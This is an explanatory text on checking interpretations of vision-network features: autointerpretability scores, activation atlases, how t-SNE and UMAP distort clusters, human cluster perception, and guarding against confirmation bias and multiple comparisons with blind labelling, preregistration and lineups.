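Participants in the forced-choice and pointing tasks don't have to put their interpretation into words, and they can look at the reference pictures while they answer. A high score therefore shows that the pictures are useful, but not whether a label such as "dog snouts" is accurate. To test the label, someone has to predict the feature's activations from the label alone.

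In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026) adapted a test of this kind from research on language models. They divide each photograph into a grid of 16 squares, and a captioning model describes every square. A language model receives the captions from five strongly activating photographs, with the feature's activation in each square, and writes an explanation. Given only this explanation and the captions of ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random, it then predicts the activation in every square. The *autointerpretability score* is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

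This test is stricter than a choice between two extreme photographs because it covers intermediate activations and places where the feature is absent. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the captions. The average score for one model fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the language model can't do well without information about what is in each square.

To see whether people would give similar results, the researchers asked 16 participants to describe two sparse autoencoder features and predict their activations on a scale from 0 to 2. Most participants recognised the features as "branches" and "water", but found predicting the activations much harder. Their average scores were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. For water, the standard deviation between people was 0.31, so even those who used the same word made very different predictions.

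Across 14 photographs, the correlation between the human and machine scores was 0.62, with a 95 per cent range from 0.13 to 0.87. This range is wide and may be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the photographs are independent, but they concern only two features. People and the language model both did better on water than on branches, which alone could produce some of the correlation. The study therefore gives encouraging but weak evidence that the machine score reflects human understanding of sparse autoencoder features in general.

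The correlation also leaves out six photographs in which the feature was inactive everywhere, because a correlation can't be calculated without variation. The language model correctly predicted no activation in four of them, and 7 of the 16 people did so in all or nearly all six. These seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. A vague label such as "nature" fits every photograph of a branch, but it also leads people to expect activation in photographs where the feature is inactive.

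## Reading a clustered map of features

The tests so far take one feature at a time. A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, so researchers also arrange pictures of them on a clustered map, with similar ones close together. People who read such a map interpret positions as well as pictures. A separate cluster of animal faces looks like a category, a wide gap looks like a large difference, and a row of gradually changing pictures looks like a scale the network uses. The layout algorithm can also produce any of these patterns.

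### Building an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the activation atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* and acknowledged its weaknesses. They ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activations at a single random position in each, away from the edges. A layer with 512 channels has 512 activations at each position, so they got one million lists of 512 numbers, called *activation vectors*.

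This sampling can miss rare features. Suppose a feature occurs in one photograph in 1,000 and covers 2 per cent of that photograph. About 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 20 of the million vectors will contain it. With 100,000 vectors, which Carter and colleagues found was often enough, about two would. The atlas covers only what the sample contains, so a reader who finds no region for a feature may wrongly conclude that the layer lacks it. The people in one atlas, for example, all have similar skin colour, which the researchers suspect reflects the training photographs.

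Next, a layout algorithm called UMAP gives each vector a position in two dimensions, keeping similar vectors together where it can. It can't preserve every distance, because at most three points can be equally far apart on a flat page. If we put four equally distant points at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs end up 41 per cent further apart than the others. In 512 dimensions, as many as 513 points can be equally far apart, so a flat map of them must show many differences in distance that don't exist among the original vectors.

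Carter and colleagues warn that the layout can be very sensitive to the algorithm's settings, and that t-SNE, the main alternative to UMAP, could produce a different layout. Similar features also appear in random places on the maps of different layers, so a change in a region's position between layers means nothing. The researchers found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

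Carter and colleagues then laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell. This leaves a manageable number of pictures, but the average may not match any real activation. Suppose half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0), from patches of fur, and half are (0, 10), from car wheels. The average is (5, 5), a mixture that no photograph produced. Its cosine similarity to either group is only 0.71. If 95 per cent of the vectors come from fur, the average is (9.5, 0.5), and the wheels practically disappear. Smaller cells mix fewer things but leave more pictures to look at. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the cell size to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram, and warn that the wrong size can hide important features.

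They also tried grouping the vectors in the original space with k-means, which keeps each group's average close to real activations. They preferred the grid because readers can zoom in and out, and because the k-means pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. Zooming is an advantage, but choosing a method because its pictures are legible raises the same problem as tuning regularisers by eye.

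A program next makes a synthetic image for each average vector v. It looks for the image whose activation vector h maximises

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which is h·v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine similarity between h and v. This favours images whose activations point in the same direction as v. Doubling v doubles every image's score and so leaves the winner unchanged, which means that the picture doesn't show how strong the average activation was. In the example, the mixed average has a length of 7.1, compared with 10 for the vectors that went into it, but its picture can look just as vivid as any other. A reader may take the resulting furry wheel for something the network recognises.

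Finally, the program labels each cell with the ImageNet class that the cell most supports. It estimates this support by multiplying each channel's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation, adding up the results, and averaging over the cell. Suppose the top three classes score 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2 for a cell in a late layer, and 0.012, 0.011 and 0.011 for a cell in an early one. A slightly different sample could have changed the early cell's label. Carter and colleagues call the top classes in early layers "fairly arbitrary", because a texture on its own is weak evidence for any class.

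Even a stable label names what a cell supports, which may not be what its picture shows. In a middle layer, cells that show water have labels such as "starfish" and "hippopotamus", although no animal is visible. One group of cells that shows windows strongly supports "fireboat" but supports "streetcar" even more, so someone who reads only the top label would miss its role in recognising fireboats.

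People may also read sequences into the finished atlas. Carter and colleagues traced one path from a single person to a crowd and another from water through beach to rocky cliffs. They caution that they drew these paths on the flat map afterwards and don't know how the paths run in the original space. Suppose the water, beach and cliff vectors are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Each pair is 14.1 apart, so the beach is not between the other two, even if the map shows all three in a row. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among the known faults of these layouts. A researcher could test a path by calculating the midpoint of its two ends in the original space, here (5, 0, 5), and checking whether any real activations lie near it.

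The atlas also hides how features combine. A patch that contains both fur and grass might belong with other fur patches or with other grass patches, but UMAP can put it in only one place.

### What t-SNE and UMAP optimise

Both algorithms concentrate on keeping neighbours together. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a share of i's neighbourhood,

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

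where d is the distance in the original space and the sum covers all points except i. The shares add up to 1, and the closest points get the largest ones. The program adjusts σᵢ until each point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the *perplexity*. It then combines the shares for each pair into a single value p, calculates a similar value q from the distances on the map, and moves the points to minimise the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all pairs.

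Because the logarithm is multiplied by p, separating close neighbours on the map increases the sum substantially. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.001, the pair adds 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023 to the sum. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, it adds −0.0023. Placing points close together on the map when they are far apart in the data increases the sum only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and these pairs leave less for true neighbours. Minimizing the sum therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together but does little to make long distances on the map match those in the data.

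Adjusting σᵢ also makes cluster size misleading. Suppose neighbouring points are 1 apart in one group and 10 apart in another. If σ is 1 in the first group and 10 in the second, the exponent is −1/2 in both, so the shares are equal and t-SNE can draw the two groups at the same size. A compact cluster of features therefore isn't necessarily more uniform than a large one. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), in *t-viSNE*, list misleading cluster size among several pitfalls that Wattenberg and colleagues had demonstrated earlier. The gaps between t-SNE clusters are also unreliable, and clusters can appear even when the data are random.

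UMAP starts by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours. It then repeatedly pulls linked points together on the map and pushes randomly chosen points away. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) found that this procedure minimises a different function from the published one. The published function gives almost every unlinked pair a repulsion weight of nearly 1, but the effective weight is (dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n. Here n is the number of points, m is the number of random points pushed away per link, and dᵢ is the total strength of point i's links, usually close to log₂ k. With k = 15, m = 5 and a million points, the effective weight is (3.9 + 3.9) × 5 / 2,000,000, or about 0.00002.

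According to Damrich and Hamprecht, UMAP mainly uses the fact that two points are linked and doesn't use most of the information about how similar they are. When they inverted the strengths of the links in a biological dataset, so that the weakest became the strongest, the map looked about as good as before.

They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring. The data were already two-dimensional and UMAP started from the correct layout, so it could have left the points where they were, but it squeezed the width of the ring almost to a line. In the InceptionV1 atlases, a vague region of mammals in one layer gives way to narrow "peninsulas" a few layers later, which Carter and colleagues interpret as concepts that the network has refined. The pictures in the peninsulas do become more specific, but UMAP can make wide shapes narrow, so the shapes add little support for this interpretation.

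The positions of whole clusters depend heavily on the starting layout. Kobak and Berens (2019) warn in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* that simple uses of t-SNE often misrepresent the overall arrangement of the data. They recommend using principal component analysis (PCA) for the starting layout, which projects the data onto the plane that keeps the most variation.

### What the proofs about t-SNE establish

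Mathematicians had already proved that t-SNE separates clusters on the map when the data contain round, well-separated clusters. A reader has to make the reverse inference, from separate clusters on the map to separate clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a reader can't determine from the map how well separated the original clusters are.

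The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves p(j|i) unchanged. Adding C multiplies each exponential in the formula by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The maps that t-SNE can produce therefore stay the same too.

Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to each squared distance gives 100 and 108, so the new distances are 10 and about 10.4. The *silhouette score* measures separation as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to points in the nearest other cluster. The score falls from (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67 to 0.4 / 10.4 = 0.04. The clusters are now barely distinguishable, yet t-SNE can draw the same two separate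 groups for both sets of distances.

Bergam and colleagues prove that every clustered dataset has such "impostors", with a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. They built one for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original. They also prove the reverse, that nearly identical datasets can give completely different maps. In a demonstration, they took 200 points that were all equally far apart and produced strikingly different layouts by making deliberately chosen changes of no more than about 1 per cent to the squared distances.

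Adding a single point can also hide clusters that t-SNE would otherwise show. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. If the points in each cluster have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, two points in the same cluster are typically about 63 (√4,000) apart, but each is only about 45 (√2,000) from the cluster's centre. When the clusters are fairly close together, the new point is near both centres, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE pulls both clusters towards it.

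A t-SNE map can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest of a finished t-SNE map can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide), however extreme the point is in the data. In practice, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. An unusual feature may therefore appear in the middle of a region of unrelated features.

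These results show what a map can fail to reveal, but not how often real maps mislead readers. The proofs also cover only t-SNE, while the main atlases use UMAP. In preliminary experiments, UMAP produced similar clusters for the real cells and the impostor, though in different positions, and was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point. UMAP therefore seems able to exaggerate clusters too, but the evidence is limited to a handful of experiments.

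Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes much of the effect of such an addition. This helps the map show real clusters, but it exaggerates them when the extra distance reflects genuine differences between the points. Readers can't tell from the picture alone which has happened.

### How people interpret the maps

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined how scientists use two-dimensional maps in 71 papers: 20 from biology, 20 from chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. They most often used the maps to compare clusters, in 46 papers (65 per cent). In 34 papers they gave a meaning to whole regions or directions of the map, and in only 9 did they interpret individual points.

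Misinterpretation is common, according to the review. Some papers treated the gaps between clusters as real distances, which the method doesn't preserve, and some defined groups by quadrant of the plot. The researchers didn't count these errors, and the 65 per cent is not an error rate. Most of the papers used PCA, for which distances between clusters are easier to justify. People most often used the maps to confirm something, which is more worrying for anyone who treats them as a source of ideas. Authors coloured the points by a known category and took visible separation as evidence that their measurements could distinguish that category. They also often left out the settings, so readers couldn't tell whether they had picked the layout that suited them.

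An interpretability researcher can easily make the same mistake as these scientists, who were not studying neural networks. If the dog features and the car features form two separate clusters, the separation looks like confirmation that the network distinguishes animals from vehicles. A classifier trained on the original vectors would test this better because it could use all the dimensions.

People can also disagree about how many clusters a fixed set of points contains. In *HPSCAN* (2023), a study of clustering methods based on human perception, people mostly saw three or fewer clusters in a scatterplot, with an agreement rate close to 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of people give the most common count for a plot, two people picked at random will give the same count at most 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher when people saw three or more clusters, but the groups with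 four, five and six clusters contained only one plot each. The result may not apply to a feature map with dozens of regions.

A count also doesn't show where people see the boundaries between clusters, since two people can both see three clusters but divide the points differently. For CLAMS, a measure of how ambiguous the clusters in a scatterplot are, Jeon and colleagues collected data that can show these differences. According to *HPSCAN*, 18 people each drew around the clusters in all 60 plots.

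The way researchers draw the plot also affects how many clusters people see. A crowdsourced experiment in *Modeling the Influence of Visual Density on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots* (2020) found that the count depends on the number of points, the spread of each cluster, and the size and opacity of the dots. Two researchers could therefore plot identical coordinates and count different numbers of clusters because one used larger dots. *Offsetting Perceptual Bias in Visual Clustering* (2024) points out that most earlier studies kept the sizes of the plot and its dots fixed, whereas people view plots on screens of many sizes. For feature maps, researchers can reduce these differences by fixing the plot size, dot size and opacity in advance and asking several people to outline the groups separately.

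### Checking a map

The easiest check is to rerun the layout with new random seeds and other reasonable settings. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. They rotated, shifted and rescaled the maps to line them up, then measured how far the points had moved. The maps were almost the same every time for some datasets but varied a great deal for others. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so a single published map would partly reflect the random seed.

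Stable layouts can also be wrong. Nylund and colleagues also used points from a single three-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, which has no separate groups. UMAP drew nearly the same map every time, with the same false patches of high and low density, because each run reflected the same chance irregularities in one sample. A researcher who reruns the layout and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the patches are real.

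The next check is to look for the clusters in the original space. Researchers can group the original vectors without using the map, then see whether the groups match the islands. They can also calculate the islands' silhouette scores from the original distances. In the worked example, this would reveal the false island, which scored 0.04. Clustering still requires human judgement, however. K-means returns ten groups if someone asks for ten, even when the data form a single cloud. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues argue in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) that clustering may distort data even more than a map does, because it typically forces every point into one of several separate groups.

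Noise in hundreds of dimensions can lower a silhouette score even when the groups are real, so a low score doesn't rule them out. If a clustering algorithm finds the same groups that appear on the map but the silhouette score is low, the researcher can say that the groups exist but not that a wide gap separates them.

For an atlas, researchers should also check how mixed each cell is by computing the average cosine similarity between the cell's vectors and their mean. This value is 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction, and it was 0.71 for the equal mixture of fur and wheels. Showing a few photograph patches beside the synthetic picture would let the reader see the mixture directly.

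Comparing neighbours tests the map at a smaller scale. If 4 of a point's 10 nearest neighbours on the map are also among its 10 nearest in the original space, its *neighbourhood preservation* is 4/10, or 0.4. With 10,000 points, a random layout would average 10/9,999, or about 0.001, so a score of 0.4 is almost certainly not the result of random placement.

If four of a point's ten nearest neighbours on the map are also among its ten nearest in the original space, the map might be nearly right or seriously wrong. The other six might rank 11th to 16th in the original space, which is a small error, or around 5,000th, which means the map places distant points beside it. Counting how many of the ten map neighbours are among the 50 nearest in the original space distinguishes the two cases, because the count is ten in the first and four in the second.

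The score also doesn't measure gaps. The impostor datasets keep every point's neighbours in the same order as in the original, so an impostor and the original get identical preservation scores for the same map. An average over the whole map can also be misleading, since half the points might score 0.8 and the other half zero. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues therefore measure preservation separately for each point. Their measure is based on the overlap divided by the total number of distinct neighbours. In the example, that is 4 / (10 + 10 − 4) = 0.25. Anyone comparing scores needs to know which formula a study used. Biologists have also developed automatic checks, such as the one in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*.

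As a last check, researchers can resample the data by drawing new photographs and new positions within them, then build a second map that includes some of the vectors from the first. Suppose the first map places each of 100 pairs of shared vectors together on an island, and 90 of those pairs still share an island in the second. With ten islands of equal size, chance would keep only about ten pairs together, so the grouping is fairly stable. Using photographs from another source would also show whether the regions depend on ImageNet.

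Resampling helps expose patches that are stable but false, because each new sample has different irregularities. Nylund and colleagues suggest mapping the data repeatedly, either using random subsets or adding a little noise before each run, and then taking the median position of each point. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the false patterns without much effect on the usual quality scores. More noise, or using subsets, tended to preserve neighbourhoods less well but improved some measures of the overall arrangement. The researchers also tried several ways of drawing the variation, such as an ellipse around each point, but haven't yet tested whether these help people avoid mistakes. Another check is to see whether people can pick out the real map among maps of structureless data.

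### The case for using the maps

Some critics want researchers to stop making these maps. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts biological data so badly that the maps do more harm than good, even for exploration. To make the point, they built a program that arranges the data in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances within and between groups, the elephant map scored as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

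In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these results but argued that the maps aren't meant to preserve distances. They tested whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map shared its type, and whether they were also its nearest neighbours in the original data.

| Measure, over three datasets | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
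| Accuracy of cell type predicted from map neighbours | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Neighbours also nearest in the original data | 15–40% | Under 5% |

By this standard, the preservation score of 0.4 in the example is good. Most of a cell's neighbours on the map were not among its ten nearest in the original data, but they usually came from close by and were of the same type. The map can therefore help identify a cell's type, even though it doesn't reliably show which individual cells are most alike.

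The cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could favour maps that preserve neighbourhoods, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated data with known types. Again, t-SNE and UMAP separated the types, while PCA and the elephant didn't. On the real data, the clusters were also much clearer in the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original space. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in so many dimensions are themselves poor guides to cell type, so the clearer clusters may not be the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe. The simulation supports this explanation for data of this kind. It would need checking for a layer of a neural network, because its activations may form overlapping combinations instead of distinct types.

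The two sides agree more than they appear to. Lause and colleagues also say the maps distort distances and that researchers should test any idea from a map in the original data. de Bodt and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of UMAP, compare the maps to microscopes and telescopes because all three can reveal things nobody was looking for. Their own maps have revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and wrong labels. They also acknowledge the main danger, which is that a visual impression is hard to give up even when it is wrong.

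Activation atlases have suggested useful ideas of this kind. In one atlas, a picture that resembled both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth appeared among the features that support "great white shark". Carter and colleagues therefore suspected that a baseball could make the network mistake a grey whale for a shark, and they tested this with altered photographs.

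## Guarding against confirmation bias

Carter and colleagues tested their guess about the baseball and the shark rather than accepting it because it sounded plausible. Confirmation bias makes researchers more likely to skip that step. It can also influence which pictures they make, which ones they show and how they treat exceptions. An interpretation can then seem well supported even though nobody ran a test that could have shown it was wrong.

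In the experiments below, people explored charts or judged explanations of a classifier's predictions, or AI systems described features of language models. These related tasks show how such errors arise, but not how often people make them when they read pictures of visual features.

### Where the bias enters

Confirmation bias can enter when researchers tune a visualisation method by eye, before anyone interprets the images. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems compares this tuning to the questionable practice in psychology of changing the analysis, for example by excluding different participants, until the result is statistically significant. The network corresponds to the data, the visualisation procedure to the analysis, and the researcher's sense that an image is intelligible to the significance threshold.

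Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of settings on a unit that has no nameable meaning, and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing something that looks like a face. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one face is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Someone who sees only the published image can't tell how many attempts came before it. The researchers describe their adjustments openly, so the essay doesn't accuse anyone of deception. It concludes that the images show the most intelligible part of what a unit does, which may be only a small part.

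Choosing units because their panels look clear can also be misleading. If 1 panel in 1,000 looks clear by accident, a researcher who searches 10,000 features will find about ten clear panels that mean nothing, enough to fill a figure. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, the nine hand-picked units were hardly easier to interpret than random ones, but choosing the ten best panels out of thousands is much more selective.

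Labels and colours can also influence what readers see. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers, which drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The plot seemed to show well-defined racial clusters, and critics said it falsely implied that race is biologically determined. According to the paper, the sharp clusters were an artefact of UMAP. Colours on a feature map can likewise lead readers to expect boundaries in particular places.

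Once readers have a name for a feature, they can stretch it to cover exceptions. Suppose "dog snouts" fits six of a unit's nine photographs, and the other three show a teddy bear, a fur hat and a shaggy rug. The reader could widen the name to "soft things", which fits all nine. If 10 per cent of the photographs in the dataset show dog snouts, a random set of nine would include at least six of them only about 1 time in 16,000. If 80 per cent show something soft, nine random photographs would all fit the wider name 0.8⁹ = 13 per cent of the time. "Soft things" covers more of the panel but is much weaker evidence that the unit responds to anything in particular. (Neither figure is a proper significance level, because the reader chose both names after seeing the pictures.)

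Widening a feature's name is sometimes justified. The varied images in *Feature Visualization* were a good reason to change "tops of dog heads" to "fur texture", which still excludes most photographs. A name is too broad when hardly any photograph could contradict it.

Readers can also stop testing an interpretation too early. Someone who thinks a unit responds to snouts may check ten more photographs of dogs, find that all ten activate it strongly, and conclude that they were right. But a unit that responds to fur would also activate strongly on all ten, so the results don't favor "snouts" over "fur". A photograph of a sheepskin rug, which has fur but no snout, would be more informative than more photographs of dogs.

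### Looking at many regions

Readers can find false patterns even without a prior belief, because they look in many places. Suppose a reader inspects 40 regions of a clustered map, and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a spurious pattern. If the regions are independent, the chance that at least one shows a spurious pattern is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*.

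Regions of the same map aren't independent, because they come from the same sample and the same layout. In the extreme case where spurious patterns appear in every region or in none, the chance of seeing any would be only 5 per cent. But dependence doesn't change the average number of spurious patterns, which is still 40 × 0.05 = 2. It makes them more likely to appear together, and a reader may then take one as support for another.

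*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous 2009 brain study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. That analysis did not correct for the large number of points tested.

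People also make this kind of error by eye. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) asked people to explore synthetic datasets, in which the researchers knew which patterns were real, and report what they found. More than 60 per cent of the reported findings were false. Zgraggen and colleagues note that people often compare a chart with a mental image of what they hope to find, such as a trend, and that each further comparison is another chance to find it in noise.

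The figure of 60 per cent doesn't carry over directly to feature maps, because the share of false findings depends on how many real patterns the map contains. Suppose a reader notices 80 per cent of real patterns and sees a false one in 5 per cent of empty regions. If 20 of the 40 regions contain a real pattern, the reader will report about 16 real patterns and 1 false one, so about 6 per cent of the findings are false. If only 2 regions contain a real pattern, the same reader will report about 1.6 real patterns and 1.9 false ones, so about 54 per cent are false.

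Statistical corrections work on the *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if there were nothing to find. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 40 regions a pattern needs a p-value below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5 per cent, whether or not the regions are independent, but it rejects many real patterns. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / 40, and accepts every pattern up to that point. If the tests are independent, false findings make up at most 5 per cent of the accepted patterns on average.

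People don't correct well for multiple comparisons by intuition. In a crowdsourced experiment, *Odds and insights* tested whether people would make fewer false discoveries if the rewards favoured caution and the charts showed uncertainty. Participants controlled false discoveries less well than the Benjamini–Hochberg method, but with some displays of uncertainty they made fewer than they would have with no correction. Showing uncertainty on a map may therefore help, but it doesn't replace counting the comparisons.

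Comparisons are hard to count because a glance at a region that looks dull is also a comparison, and researchers rarely record those glances. A researcher who reports 3 interesting regions after looking at 40 has made 40 comparisons. Zgraggen and colleagues found that an analysis accounting for every comparison, including those that led to no finding, did about as well as checking the findings on a separate dataset. Researchers who don't want to set aside data for checking can therefore keep a complete log of where they looked, although this is tedious and easy to do badly.

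### Believing an explanation because it is there

A visual explanation can also seem convincing when the prediction it explains is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. In one task, each person saw a photograph, a classifier's prediction and a visual explanation of it, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers left out the class names and used mostly bird species, so people had to rely on the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

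The studies covered four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the regions that support a class. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons as a decision tree.

| Photographs and method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
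| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, people accepted 60 per cent of the wrong predictions. They accepted more of the correct predictions in every study, so the explanations contained some useful information. But for three of the six combinations, the difference was about 5 percentage points or less.

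Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The results show a strong tendency to accept predictions, but the explanations may not have caused it. People may expect a computer to be right most of the time, or may simply prefer to answer "yes". The researchers did not include a group that judged predictions without explanations, reasoning that its members would have had no basis for their judgments. Such a group could still have shown how often people accept predictions when they see no explanation. If it had accepted 60 per cent of them, the explanations would have added nothing to people's trust.

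People also overestimated how well they understood the methods. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after finishing the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better. Readers of feature panels rarely get a score. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether others would agree with them, so readers need safeguards that work even when they feel sure.

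### Ways to give a reading a chance to fail

*Blind labelling* keeps names and colours from suggesting an answer. It requires two people, one to prepare the unlabelled panels and another to read them, because whoever built the visual summary already knows what it is supposed to show. On a clustered map, the reader draws the boundaries before seeing the colours. Blind labelling also removes information that could help, such as which class a unit supports, so the reader may miss a correct interpretation that would be obvious in context.

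Kim and colleagues provide weak evidence that labels mislead. In a version of the ImageNet studies where people chose the correct prediction from four, some were told the true class of the photograph. They scored 49.2 per cent with GradCAM and 34.8 per cent with BagNet, compared with 51.2 and 38.4 per cent for people who weren't told. The researchers suggest that a class name makes people prefer the heatmap that covers the named object most neatly. But with 50 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the margin of error on each comparison is about 11 points, so chance could easily explain both results. The stronger reason to hide labels is that people who have seen one can no longer interpret the visual summary independently.

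Writing down an interpretation before looking at more evidence makes it harder to stretch the interpretation to fit. The note should include what would refute it. For example, a researcher might write, "This unit responds to dog snouts. I will give up this interpretation if fewer than 8 of 10 new photographs of snouts activate it above half its maximum, or if more than 2 of 10 photographs of dogs facing away do." If six of the photographs of dogs facing away do, the researcher can still switch to "fur", but that is a new interpretation and needs its own test on other photographs.

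The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems notes that research on feature visualisation has no culture of specifying procedures in advance. It accepts exploration as a necessary first step but recommends that researchers say which results are exploratory. The practical drawback of specifying a procedure in advance is that a reader must set aside photographs for testing and choose thresholds with little to base them on. A badly chosen threshold can also lead to the rejection of a roughly correct reading, so the researcher should report the activations as well as the verdict.

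*Random choice of features* prevents a team from treating its clearest panels as representative. Suppose a team draws 50 features at random from an autoencoder with 24,576, and readers can name 40 of them. The team can then estimate that readers could name 80 per cent of all the autoencoder's features, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Ten panels chosen for their appeal would support no such estimate. But random samples contain many dull panels, and they are a poor way to find rare features, since a sample of 50 has only a 0.2 per cent chance of including any particular one. A team can also search for rare features, as long as it doesn't present them as typical.

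Readers can avoid looking only for support by considering *rival readings*. Before testing "snouts", the reader writes down at least one other explanation, such as "fur", and looks for photographs that fit only one of the two. *HIVE* used a similar idea in a second task, which showed people four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and asked them to pick the correct one. This kept them from simply approving a single prediction. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

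When the classifier was right, people picked the correct bird species 71.2 per cent of the time with GradCAM and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, people using GradCAM picked the correct species only 26.4 per cent of the time, but they identified the species the classifier had predicted 53.6 per cent of the time. Comparing the heatmaps helped them see what the classifier favoured, but not whether it was right. Comparing rival readings of a feature also helps only if the evidence distinguishes between them and one of them is correct. Someone who carefully compares "snouts" with "eyes" may still reach the wrong answer because the feature represents neither.

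Testing people needn't cost much. Kim and colleagues paid $70 in total for the 50 participants in one GradCAM study, at $12 an hour. They say the greater burden is the time and expertise needed to design the study.

### The lineup

A *lineup* tests whether a visible pattern is stronger than the patterns that chance produces. Viewers try to pick the real plot from among 19 *null plots*, which researchers make from data without that pattern. The name comes from police lineups, where a witness tries to pick the suspect from a row of other people. Buja and colleagues proposed the method in 2009, and Wickham and colleagues presented it to visualisation researchers in 2010.

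For a clustered map, a researcher could generate 19 datasets with the same averages and correlations as the real activations but no separate groups. The researcher runs UMAP on all 20 datasets with the same settings and places the real map at a random position among the null maps. UMAP will also draw false patches in the null maps, so viewers can't identify the real one by its patchiness alone. To test colours, the researcher can keep the real map and shuffle the colours among its points 19 times. For a collage, the researcher could use sets of nine random photographs as the null plots and ask viewers, "Which set has something in common?"

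If the real map looks no different from the others, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. Suppose two of five viewers do so. The probability that at least two would pick it by chance is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.023.

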